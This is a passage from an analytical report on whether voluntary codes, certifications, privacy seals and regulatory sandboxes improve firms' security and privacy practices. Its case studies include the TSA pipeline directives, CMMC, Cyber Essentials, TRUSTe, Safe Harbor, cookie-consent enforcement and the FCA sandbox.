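In May 2021 criminals attacked the business systems of Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks up files until the victim pays. According to GAO, the company then disconnected systems that control the pipeline to keep the attackers out of them. The resulting pipeline shutdown caused fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that the attackers had entered through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.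 Members of Congress asked why the company had put off a voluntary TSA security review, and Blount blamed the pandemic and a move to new offices.

TSA issued a binding directive that month and another in July. The first required operators to look for gaps in their security and report them. The second required certain operators to adopt specific protections against attack, write a contingency plan and review the design of their systems every year. TSA's administrator, David Pekoske, described it as a mandate for the most critical pipelines "to do some of those best practices", in remarks reported by PubKGroup, which covers government contracting.

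Despite years of voluntary guidance, TSA did not have a complete set of measures to make compulsory. GAO considered the directives important because the voluntary guidelines lacked key strategies for reducing cyber risk.

Making the requirements binding did not keep them up to date either. In January 2024 GAO found that the directives did not match leading practice on ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them. ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* reports that TSA had also not carried out four of the six cybersecurity recommendations GAO made in 2018. If an agency is slow to revise its guidance, making that guidance binding probably won't speed up the revisions.

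TSA rewrote the July directive in 2022 after operators complained that it was too prescriptive. The new version let them propose their own ways of reaching required results, which brought it closer to a management-based rule.

No public figures show how many operators had the required controls before and after the directives, and TSA kept most of the second directive secret at first. Even with such figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of the directives from that of the attack, because pipeline executives saw what had happened to Colonial and some would have tightened security without an order from TSA.

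### Defence contractors and self-attestation

American defence contractors that held sensitive but unclassified military information were bound by a federal standard rather than a voluntary code. Their contracts required them to follow NIST SP 800-171, which contains 110 requirements, including access controls and staff training. The Department of Defense generally took the contractors' word that they met the requirements.

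DoD's inspector general audited nine contractors in 2019, according to PubKGroup's *Findings of DoD Audit and Recommendations for Cyber Enforcement*. Some did not scan their networks for vulnerabilities or fix serious ones. *Uncontrolled Information* (2019), a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also lists weaknesses in passwords, multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and removable media such as USB sticks. The inspector general concluded that contractors were not consistently following the standard.

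The findings from nine firms don't establish how common these failings were among the many thousands of contractors. They do show that basic gaps can remain despite a legal duty when the regulator does not check compliance. The controls were not obscure, and losing its contracts would have hurt a contractor badly.

DoD announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification in 2019 to move away from self-attestation, according to the programme's final rule (DoD, 2024). For contractors with the sensitive information in question, the programme mostly keeps the existing requirements and adds a way of assessing them (DoD, 2023), which makes it a useful case here. Contracts began to include the certification rules in November 2025. The first year relied mainly on self-assessment, and DoD scheduled wider use of outside assessors for November 2026.

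The outside assessors need checking too. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how the programme approves them and, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk, concluded that DoD had not implemented the process effectively. An assessor that passes everyone would make a weak contractor's security claims more convincing without making the contractor any safer.

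DoD OIG has also tried something closer to governing by example. It published a special report on weaknesses its audits had repeatedly found, so that contractors could check for them before attesting. The report resembles the FCA's examples of poor practice. DoD OIG suggested that contracting officers use it too, which gives contractors another reason to read it.

It is too early to say whether certification has improved security. A high pass rate would not show that it had, because it would count contractors that already complied along with those that improved. It would also leave out firms that gave up defence work to avoid the assessment, and these may include some of the weakest.

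### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. The scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access limits, malware protection, and prompt updates. At the standard level, the organisation completes a questionnaire and a certification body reviews it. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests. Certification is voluntary for most firms, but suppliers need it for some government contracts.

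According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of the more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate at the end of February 2024, ten years after the launch. That is about 0.6%. Most British businesses are people working alone, but even measured against the roughly 1.4 million that have employees, uptake is only around 2%.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. Feryal Clark, then the cybersecurity minister, cited it in a speech and said "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits.

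The figure does not prove that certification prevents attacks. NCSC describes a simple comparison between two groups and mentions no adjustment for size, industry or previous security, so part of the difference could arise because careful organisations are more likely to get certified. In a hypothetical example, half of the uncertified organisations with insurance are careful and make claims at a rate of 1% a year, while the other half are careless and claim at 24%, so the group's average is 12.5%. If only careful organisations apply for certificates, and the certificate changes nothing, the certified group's rate is 1%, which is 92% lower.

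Careless organisations would have to claim 24 times as often as careful ones for selection to explain the entire gap. That seems a lot, so some of the difference is probably real. But the way firms get insurance could also make the certified group claim less often than the other group, even if both were attacked equally often. A small firm that received free cover with its certificate may forget that it has it, and a firm that bought a policy may have done so because it expected trouble.

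Insurers could make the comparison fairer by adjusting for turnover, industry and past claims, which they usually know.

The UK government commissioned an independent study, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). According to the summary in the government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that also use other standards and accreditations. This suggests that the scheme attracts some organisations that already took security seriously, as Performance Track attracted factories that joined other programmes.

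Clark also said that organisations that require their suppliers to hold the certificate have fewer incidents involving those suppliers, though her speech gave no figure. This claim may be more relevant to weak firms. A supplier that needs the certificate to keep a customer is not volunteering in the ordinary sense, so the requirement can reach firms that would never have applied by themselves. Customers that impose it may also choose safer suppliers in other ways, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. Even so, several of Britain's largest banks have joined NCSC in promoting the certificate in supply chains, and pressure from customers seems more likely to reach a reluctant small firm than another case study.

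### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) invited software companies to sign its *Secure by Design Pledge*, a voluntary and not legally binding commitment to make progress on seven goals within a year. The goals include wider use of multifactor authentication and fewer default passwords. Companies that make measurable progress should publish an account of it, and CISA encourages those that do not to explain their difficulties.

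*CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), an article by the security vendor Bright Defense, counts 367 signatories to the pledge. Halfway through the first year, Jack Cable, a senior technical adviser who helped lead the initiative, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that it had "exceeded expectations".

The public evidence consists mainly of the companies' own accounts. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to posts by firms such as Microsoft, Fortinet and Snowflake. Some describe substantial changes, such as Snowflake's plan to block logins that use only a password. But earlier in 2024, criminals had used stolen passwords to break into many Snowflake customers' accounts, so the company had a strong reason to act apart from the pledge. The security company Sophos reported meeting the core requirements of all seven goals, but it had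 made multifactor authentication compulsory for its users before the pledge, according to The Record.

CISA could check several of the goals itself and compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. The IoT Security Foundation's method would work, since an outsider can see whether a company has a disclosure policy or forces customers to change a default password. Without such a comparison, the list of signatories mostly shows which companies wanted to sign and is little evidence of whether signing changed their practices.

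### What the codes gave the law

The best defence of the voluntary stage is that officials used it to work out what the law should contain. They drafted and revised the thirteen guidelines in Britain's code with industry, academics and consumer groups. The NCSC then advised that three of the guidelines would make the most fundamental difference, because the other precautions achieve little if nobody can report a flaw and users do not know whether their device still receives updates.

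A European standards body also turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a full standard in 2020. The UK government's *Secure by design* describes the Act's requirements as based on the code and that standard. Australia replaced its own voluntary code with mandatory rules on 4 March 2026, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*. Makers consulted for the DSIT study liked the government's gradual approach of starting with a few requirements from a longer list they already knew. A law written from scratch in 2018 might have demanded too much, or the wrong things.

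This is a benefit, but it came through legislation and did little for weak firms while the code had no law behind it. The voluntary period also tested the code only in part, because people had argued over the text but few makers had tried to follow all of it. Makers later told the DSIT researchers that complex global supply chains made it hard to state a minimum update period. Almost none had been doing so voluntarily, so the government had little chance to discover the problem in advance. The law also left makers unsure whether it covered certain Bluetooth products and worried that they would have to scrap unsold stock. A voluntary code would not have revealed these problems, because nobody needs to know exactly where it applies.

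The voluntary stage also let insecure devices stay on sale for the five and a half years between the final code and the law's requirements, and people kept buying them. Many are still in use, since owners often keep a product until it stops working or pass it on to a relative.

These cases do not show how much of the change came from a code and how much from the expectation that a law would follow. Britain began consulting on regulation in May 2019, seven months after publishing the final code. A maker that introduced a disclosure policy in 2021 may have admired the code or may have been preparing for the Act, and the yearly count does not distinguish the two. Britain also did not impose the duties without a code first, so there is no comparison to show how much the code eased the law's introduction.

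They also measure controls and paperwork more than harm. A camera with a unique password, a reporting address and a published support date can still have a serious flaw. To find out whether the Act made homes safer, researchers would need to count infected devices by maker and model before and after April 2024, and account for older devices that the law never covered.

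## Do privacy seals and certificates identify the better firms?

A privacy seal can be useful without improving any firm's practices if it tells customers which firms are already careful. Websites have displayed these seals since the late 1990s, and researchers have compared what the holders promised with what they did. Sites with the best-known American seal were worse, on average, than sites without it. Many firms also fell well short of binding privacy law, at least until regulators began checking them one by one.

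### What websites promised

In the late 1990s the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to decide whether to ask Congress for an online privacy law or let industry regulate itself. Its staff compared websites' privacy statements with four "fair information practices". These called for sites to tell visitors what data they collect and how they use it (notice), let visitors refuse further uses (choice), let them see and correct their records (access), and protect the data (security).

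The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) combines its surveys from 1998 and 2000 with one that Mary Culnan of Georgetown University ran in 1999.

| Year | Random sample: any privacy statement | Random sample: all four practices, at least in part | Busiest sites: any privacy statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 14% | Not measured | 71% |
| 1999 | 66% | 10% | 93% |
| 2000 | 88% | 20% | 100% |

The jump from 14% to 66% exaggerates the progress. The 1998 sample represented all US commercial websites, according to the FTC, while the later samples came only from sites with heavy traffic. The figure for the busiest sites, which give a fairer comparison, rose from 71% to 100%.

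The FTC's test was also generous. A site that said only "This is a Secure Order Form" counted as having a privacy statement. A site earned credit for access if visitors could update an email address, whatever else it held about them. Even so, among sites that collected personal information in 2000, only 20% of the random sample covered all four practices, compared with 42% of the busiest sites. Staff could judge only what sites promised, but they did find that 57% of the random sample let other companies place cookies, the small files that can track visitors from site to site, and that only 22% of those sites disclosed it.

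About 8% of the random sample, or 27 sites, displayed a seal, and 52% of those covered all four practices. If all 27 collected personal information, the figure for sites without a seal was about 17%. Sites with a seal were therefore better on paper, although nearly half of them failed this lenient test.

In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for legislation, having concluded that industry's efforts could not ensure that the whole market would follow the standards of its leaders. Under its existing powers, the FTC could act against a site that broke a privacy promise but generally could not require a site to make one, so a careless firm was safer with no privacy policy at all.

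*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the FTC's May 2000 report on online privacy "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to the majority's reversal on self-regulation. Thomas Leary, who supported only part of the report, warned in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that the mere mention of privacy may lead customers to think a site protects them well. Congress had passed a law on children's data four months after the FTC's 1998 report, but it did not pass the broader privacy law.

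### Why TRUSTe's seal attracted weaker sites

TRUSTe ran the first online privacy seal, which appeared on more than 1,200 websites by 2000. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether those sites deserved it by looking at how sites behaved instead of reading their policies.

The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with automated software. The software gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs a site offered, installed them on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman, who discloses a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, matched its ratings for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a smaller rival, BBBOnLine.

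| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Most TRUSTe-certified sites were trustworthy, but certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of web address. Sites with downloads or sign-up forms have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so Edelman also compared only those sites. The gap narrowed but was still statistically significant.

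A seal should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A customer who knew these figures would have been 97.5% confident that a random site was trustworthy, but only 94.6% confident after seeing the seal.

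Edelman blames this adverse selection, also seen in Responsible Care, on certifiers that issue seals without substantial checks. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, so a site that sent junk mail in bulk could still get a seal and look respectable. TRUSTe also earned up to $7,999 a year for each site it certified and nothing for those it refused. It had reportedly withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 onwards, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

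Customers should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, but this takes time, and the respectable companies that joined early had given it a good reputation. Edelman's historical figures fit this account. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. But these figures rely on the assumption that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

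TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to rate sites as untrustworthy too readily. It added that two of the worst sites Edelman had named were no longer members and that it had listed another by mistake. The first objection has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules did not forbid everything SiteAdvisor penalised. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still comply. But few customers would have known that, and most probably took the seal to mean that the site was decent.

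BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles complaints. Three of its certified sites failed, compared with about seven expected at the average rate. This is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Among sites with downloads or forms, Edelman's estimate is unfavourable to BBBOnLine, though not statistically significant. The thorough checks also slowed approval, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy certificates before closing the programme.

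In 2014 the FTC alleged that, between 2006 and January 2013, TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it advertised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, about as much as 25 members would have paid in a year at the top fee Edelman lists. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. The case was about a broken promise, so a certifier that openly described a low standard would have had little to fear from a similar one.

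### Safe Harbor and its successors

Governments backed the next scheme. EU law restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and the United States had no general privacy law. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, an American company could receive Europeans' data if it certified itself, declaring to the US Department of Commerce every year that it followed seven privacy principles.

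*The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008) checked every entry on the official Safe Harbor list. Only 1,109 of the 1,597 entries were current members. Connolly then tested those members on one principle, which required them to give people a way to enforce their rights. Companies failed if their privacy policy was missing, did not mention Safe Harbor or did not name anyone to hear a dispute. Only 348 passed, and just 54 of those covered all the kinds of data they handled.

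Some of these exclusions were debatable. Connolly rejected 151 companies because people needed a password or had to contact the company to see its policy, and 107 because their arbitrators were too expensive for consumers. One arbitration service charged at least $120 an hour, with a four-hour minimum and a $950 administration fee. But even if all 258 had passed, about 45% of current members would still have failed.

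Another 206 companies falsely claimed on their websites to be Safe Harbor members. Private seal schemes such as TRUSTe had accredited 36 of them as members, which made their false claims more convincing.

Connolly's *EU/US Safe Harbor* (2013) reports that the number of false claims of membership had risen to 427 by September 2013. The scheme had also grown, so the share of membership claims that were false changed little, from about 16% in 2008 to about 14% in 2013. In that time more members had posted proper policies, and the FTC had brought six cases over false claims, all against small companies and without sanctions. Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* (2014) reports that another twelve companies settled in January 2014.

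The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because American intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data. It struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. The current scheme, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), but an appeal is pending. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) argues that a ruling allowing the US president to dismiss FTC commissioners has also undermined the framework. EU and US officials disagree, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

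More than 3,700 organisations now take part in the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, and 47% of participants had fewer than 100 employees as of March, according to IAPP (2026), the privacy professionals' association. Annual fees run from $390 to $8,295. But companies still certify themselves. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, tells European firms to check that an American recipient's certification is active and covers the data in question (EDPB, 2026). The *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles* warn that a company which keeps claiming membership after its removal may face enforcement. Hundreds of companies falsely claimed Safe Harbor membership despite the same risk. Repeating Connolly's count would show whether companies now take the warning more seriously.

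### Certificates backed by data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, tries to combine voluntary marks with binding duties. Industries can write codes of conduct and have an accredited body monitor members, and firms can seek certification against criteria that the authorities have approved. A certificate lasts at most three years, and the certifier must withdraw it if the firm no longer qualifies. Neither a code nor a certificate excuses a firm from the law, but authorities consider both when they set fines.

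Progress has been slow. The first two Europe-wide codes, both for cloud computing services, won approval in 2021. The EDPB approved the first European Data Protection Seal, Europrivacy, in October 2022, more than four years after the law took effect.

In 2026 it approved updated criteria for the seal, along with a version that firms outside Europe can use to receive Europeans' data. This version could compete with the Data Privacy Framework, but its requirements are much stricter. National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers* lists third-party certification, periodic audits, a data protection officer and a risk assessment for each transfer. A firm must also suspend transfers if it can no longer meet the standard. Europrivacy expects the approval to strengthen trust in international transfers. Whether it does will depend on how many firms apply,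 and some can instead certify themselves under the Framework for $390.

Singapore's Data Protection Trustmark dates from 2019. IMDA, which publishes volunteers' accounts of their AI agents, is stricter with the mark. An independent assessor examines the applicant's policies and practices, and the mark expires after three years. In 2025 Singapore turned the requirements into a national standard. Hundreds of firms hold the mark in an economy with more than 300,000 enterprises, so most firms without it have never applied. A customer can reasonably take the mark as a good sign but can infer almost nothing from its absence. Like Cyber Essentials, it is therefore a poor tool for finding the weakest firms.

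### Did a binding rule do better?

European law requires websites to obtain consent before they use cookies for purposes such as advertising, and the GDPR sets the standard for valid consent. Researchers can check compliance from outside, as the FTC's staff did, so they can test the law in the same way as the seals.

The GDPR did change what sites displayed. Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, followed the most popular websites in each EU country. By the end of May 2018, 62.1% showed a cookie notice, up 16 percentage points from January.

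*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading suppliers of consent pop-ups, and found that many of the notices broke the rules. Only 11.8% of the sites met three minimal conditions: visitors had to take a clear action to consent, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

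Nouwens and colleagues also tested eight pop-up designs on 40 volunteers. Removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A site that followed the law therefore gave up data that its less scrupulous competitors collected, and in 2020 it had little reason to expect a regulator to act against them.

*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula et al., 2024) was a larger audit and found a worse problem. It used software to click through the cookie notices on 97,000 websites popular in the EU and compare the choice made with the cookies that followed. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected their data anyway. The software sometimes misclassified a cookie's purpose, but these errors seem unlikely to account for the whole result.

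These results are no better than TRUSTe's, and in some ways worse, because every site had a legal duty to comply. They are not directly comparable with the FTC's 20% or Edelman's 5.4%, which come from different tests. But they show that making a standard compulsory is not enough to improve the worst sites' practices.

Enforcement had more effect. At the end of 2021 the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google added a "reject all" button across Europe within months.

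Warnings alone had a partial effect. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian campaign group, sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies. Within 30 days they had fixed 42% of the violations, but 82% of the companies still had at least one left.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) went further and checked sites systematically. In November 2023 it wrote to 53 of the country's 100 most visited websites and threatened enforcement. By the end of January, 38 had changed their notices and four more had promised to. The ICO then extended the checks to the top 1,000 sites and raised concerns with 134 of the first 200 it checked. In December 2025 it reported that more than 95% of the 1,000 met its requirements.

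The ICO had no comparison group, but its letters probably caused most of the improvement, because sites changed quickly after receiving them and many had ignored the same rule for years. Many of the weakest sites probably got no letter. Checking every small site would be impractical, and Nouwens and colleagues suggest concentrating on the few companies that supply the pop-ups, whose default settings affect many sites.

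The size of fines is a poorer guide to compliance. National authorities imposed €1.15 billion in 2025, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025, European Data Protection Board report*. Ireland's €530 million fine on TikTok was equal to nearly half of that total. The operator of a small website would learn little from the total about the chance of being inspected.

### When a mark tells buyers something

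A privacy seal or certificate separates careful firms from careless ones when it costs the careless ones more to get. A fee does not do this, because both kinds of firm pay it. Suppose a seal brings in $50,000 of extra business a year. If it costs $2,000 and a signature, every firm should want it, and the careless ones may want it most. If an inspector must first see working safeguards, a careful firm might spend $10,000 preparing while a careless one would have to spend $80,000 installing them, so only the careful firm would apply. A careless firm might still install the safeguards for other reasons, but then it would deserve the seal.

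Whether a seal identifies the better firms depends on what the inspector checks. BBBOnLine's checks probably kept out some bad sites that TRUSTe let in, but an auditor who reads policies would have passed many of the sites that ignored visitors' refusals. Certification of Responsible Care had a similar weakness, because it examined management systems and not emissions. SiteAdvisor's method was better suited to the job because it used sites as a customer would and recorded what happened.

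A certifier paid only by successful applicants has a reason to be lenient, and leniency may take years to damage its reputation. A regulator could charge the fee whether or not the applicant passes, or assign assessors to applicants.

A firm can still let its safeguards lapse after it is certified. If doing so saves $30,000 a year and losing the mark would cost $50,000, the threat of removal alone will stop the firm only if it believes the chance of removal is above 60%. TRUSTe withdrew two seals in ten years, which puts the chance for any one site at roughly one in 5,000 a year. Some firms would behave well anyway, and public removal might cost them far more than the mark was worth, but a certifier that almost never removes anyone is relying on firms to maintain their safeguards voluntarily.

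Buyers can therefore learn a good deal about a mark from how often its certifier rejects applicants and removes holders. A wholesaler comparing two certified invoice agents could ask the certifier how many of each there were last year. If there were none of either, the certificate should not affect the choice.

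## What do regulatory sandboxes change?

Britain's FCA runs a regulatory sandbox in which selected firms test a new product on real customers under supervision. By the end of 2023 it had accepted 172 of 629 applications (27%), according to the FCA's review of ten years of its innovation services. Because most applications fail, investors and customers can learn something from a firm's place in the sandbox. But the FCA selects mainly for new products that could benefit consumers and are ready to test, so a place is weaker evidence of how carefully a firm behaves.

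### From application to exit

A firm applies to the FCA's sandbox with a description of its product and a testing plan. The *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* page describes the steps that follow. Staff take two to three weeks to check whether the firm qualifies, and a panel of senior officials takes another eight to twelve weeks to decide. A successful firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare. If the product involves a regulated activity, the firm must also obtain authorisation, which the FCA restricts to the agreed test. Tests usually last about six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report, and can apply to have the restrictions lifted.

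The FCA can also give a firm individual guidance on how a rule applies, or waive or modify some of its own rules. When it set up the scheme in 2016, the FCA said in rare cases it might promise not to take disciplinary action. Such a promise lasts only as long as the test and does not reduce what the firm owes its customers. Retail customers keep their existing rights, and every firm needs a plan for ending the test fairly.

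Other safeguards depend on the product. In its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the FCA mentions extra capital, simulated attacks on a firm's systems, and a qualified adviser who checks automated financial advice. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. For an invoice agent, similar safeguards might be a payment cap, a clerk's approval, and a promise to cover misdirected payments.

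But the invoice agent probably wouldn't get into the sandbox, because the FCA is less likely to support conventional payment services or operational tools unless they offer something clearly new. A firm with an ordinary product and poor controls therefore has little chance of getting in, although it may need the supervision most.

### What outsiders can read

The FCA keeps firms' proposals confidential and receives their final reports. Other firms have to learn from what the FCA chooses to publish, so these publications are showcased examples.

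The FCA's public list of accepted firms is the least informative source, because it describes each product in a sentence or two and does not explain how the test went. The 2017 report is more useful. Its accounts are mostly anonymous, but they describe safeguards and difficulties as well as successes. For instance, a competitor could learn that the firms that used digital currencies for transfers ran into volatile prices, uncertain delivery times and transaction fees, and that another firm closed its test early because too few customers signed up.

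The ten-year review names the firms, but its case studies mostly cover the product, the FCA's help and the firm's later growth. The entry for Globacap, which built a platform for raising capital, includes a grateful quotation from the firm and mentions its place among Britain's fastest-growing technology companies. It does not explain which safeguards Globacap used, so a reader would learn more about the benefits of joining the sandbox than about how to run a safe platform.

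### The effect on funding

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied whether the sandbox helped financial technology firms raise money. It used data on British firms from 2014 to mid-2019 and made two comparisons to deal with selection effects.

The first comparison used only firms that entered the sandbox at some point. The FCA admitted them in five groups between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that joined later. The second comparison matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, location, industry, business stage and chief executive's sex.

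Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, which Cornelli and colleagues put at $700,000 for an average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, an increase of roughly half. The effect appeared almost immediately and faded after about two years.

The 15% figure for capital raised is less reliable than the 50% figure for the chance of raising any. If a firm is 50% more likely to raise money and its deals stay the same size, its expected capital should also rise by 50%. The mismatch probably comes from how the researchers measured capital. They took the logarithm of the amount plus one so that they could include the roughly 94% of quarters in which a firm raised nothing. With so many zeros, the result depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars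 or millions of dollars, and doesn't translate neatly into a percentage.

Cornelli and colleagues considered three explanations for the increase. The sandbox might simply be good publicity, acceptance might reassure investors about a firm's quality, or the case officer's help might reduce legal costs and uncertainty. They favoured the last two because the gains were greatest where investors knew least. Young and small firms benefited most, and entrants attracted more first-time investors and more American investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less, probably because they needed the case officer's advice less.

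The case against publicity as the explanation is weaker, because publicity would also help obscure firms most, as the researchers acknowledge. The order in which firms entered may not have been random either. Cornelli and colleagues found few measurable differences between the five groups, and funding had not been rising faster at firms about to enter. But the FCA had said in 2016 that it would first choose the firms with the most feasible tests, and a firm ready for a live test is probably also ready to approach investors.

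*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reached a different conclusion. It matched each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same industry and year. Sandbox firms had more employees and raised money more often, but they were already stronger when they joined. They raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. The matched firms raised money in 12.8% of quarters.

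Both samples are small, with 56 sandbox firms in the main analysis by Cornelli and colleagues and 38 in the fundraising analysis by Hellmann and colleagues. The two studies also used different statistical controls, which Hellmann and colleagues suggest may explain part of the disagreement. The FCA seems to have picked firms that investors already liked, but it is less clear how much the sandbox added.

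Hellmann and colleagues also looked for effects on firms outside the sandbox, which matter more for governing by example. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more start-ups outside the scheme raised money after a year. One possible reason is that outsiders learned what the regulator would accept. For example, the FCA had allowed a crowdfunding platform to let investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same permission.

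This is some of the best evidence that firms learn from each other's dealings with a regulator, though it isn't strong. The researchers tested nine quarters for each outcome, and only a few of the results were significant. Firms may also have entered the sandbox because their industry was about to grow.

Neither study measures whether firms behaved more safely. A firm can spend extra capital on better controls or on selling a badly controlled product to more people. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of their study, adds that entrants were more likely to survive and to obtain patents, but neither outcome measures safety.

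The FCA has mostly used similar measures of success. In 2017 it reported that about 90% of the firms that had completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and that at least 40% had received investment. It also reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards, which is closer to a measure of conduct but covers only small, supervised tests. In *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), it said that early evidence suggested better outcomes for consumers, but acknowledged limitations in its analysis. Complaints, customer losses and rule breaches in the years after the tests would be better measures of conduct.

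### Riskwashing

Brown and Piroska (2021) argue in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* that the sandbox makes financial technology look safer than it is. They call this "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes a product when it makes the product seem less risky through activities that only superficially resemble assessing and reducing risk.

A sandbox might make a product's risks harder to judge, for three reasons. A test with a few carefully chosen customers cannot show how a product would affect the whole financial system. The regulator and the firm also settle matters in private, so outsiders get a selective account of the risks. Finally, the regulator's staff help shape the product, which makes it hard for them to judge it independently at the end.

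The first objection applies particularly well to AI agents. A bank could test a payment agent on 500 customers without error and learn nothing about what happens when a million agents built on the same model pay the same fraudulent invoice.

Brown and Piroska's case rests mainly on the FCA's publications and other commentary, partly because the sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions. They show how riskwashing could happen but not how often it does, and they do not identify a product that passed through the sandbox and then harmed customers because people trusted it too much.

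The FCA replies that it does not endorse firms. It tells applicants to avoid "seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement" and directs the public to its official register to check what a firm may do. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page states that the scheme is "not regulatory exempt" and that firms remain responsible for complying with the rules. For the Supercharged Sandbox, a newer scheme for AI experiments, the law firm Charltons Quantum quotes a similar disclaimer that participation "does not indicate FCA approval, endorsement, or authorisation".

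Despite these clear statements, firms and investors seem to treat acceptance into the sandbox as a good sign about a firm. In a survey by Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance, some participants called acceptance a "badge of honour" and believed it made them more credible with customers and investors, FF News reported. The FCA has encouraged this impression. It counted reassurance to investors among the sandbox's early successes, and its ten-year review prominently reports that sandbox firms are 50% more likely to raise funding than their peers.

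Some of the credibility is deserved because the FCA, unlike TRUSTe, turns away most applicants and watches the firms it accepts. An investor can reasonably conclude that someone has examined the firm's legal position, but a customer who concludes that the product is safe is relying on something the FCA did not set out to certify.

Knight and Mitchell warn in *The Sandbox Paradox* that a sandbox may unfairly disadvantage the firms outside it. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce this problem by regularly publishing what they learn, which is a good reason to publish detailed reports rather than short success stories.

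### Data protection sandboxes

Data protection regulators publish fuller accounts. Britain's ICO opened its own sandbox in 2019, choosing ten projects from 64 applicants. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, followed with one for AI and chose its first projects in 2021. Both regulators advise projects on how data protection law applies to them, but neither can suspend that law. They then publish an exit report that describes the project, the legal questions it raised and the conclusions.

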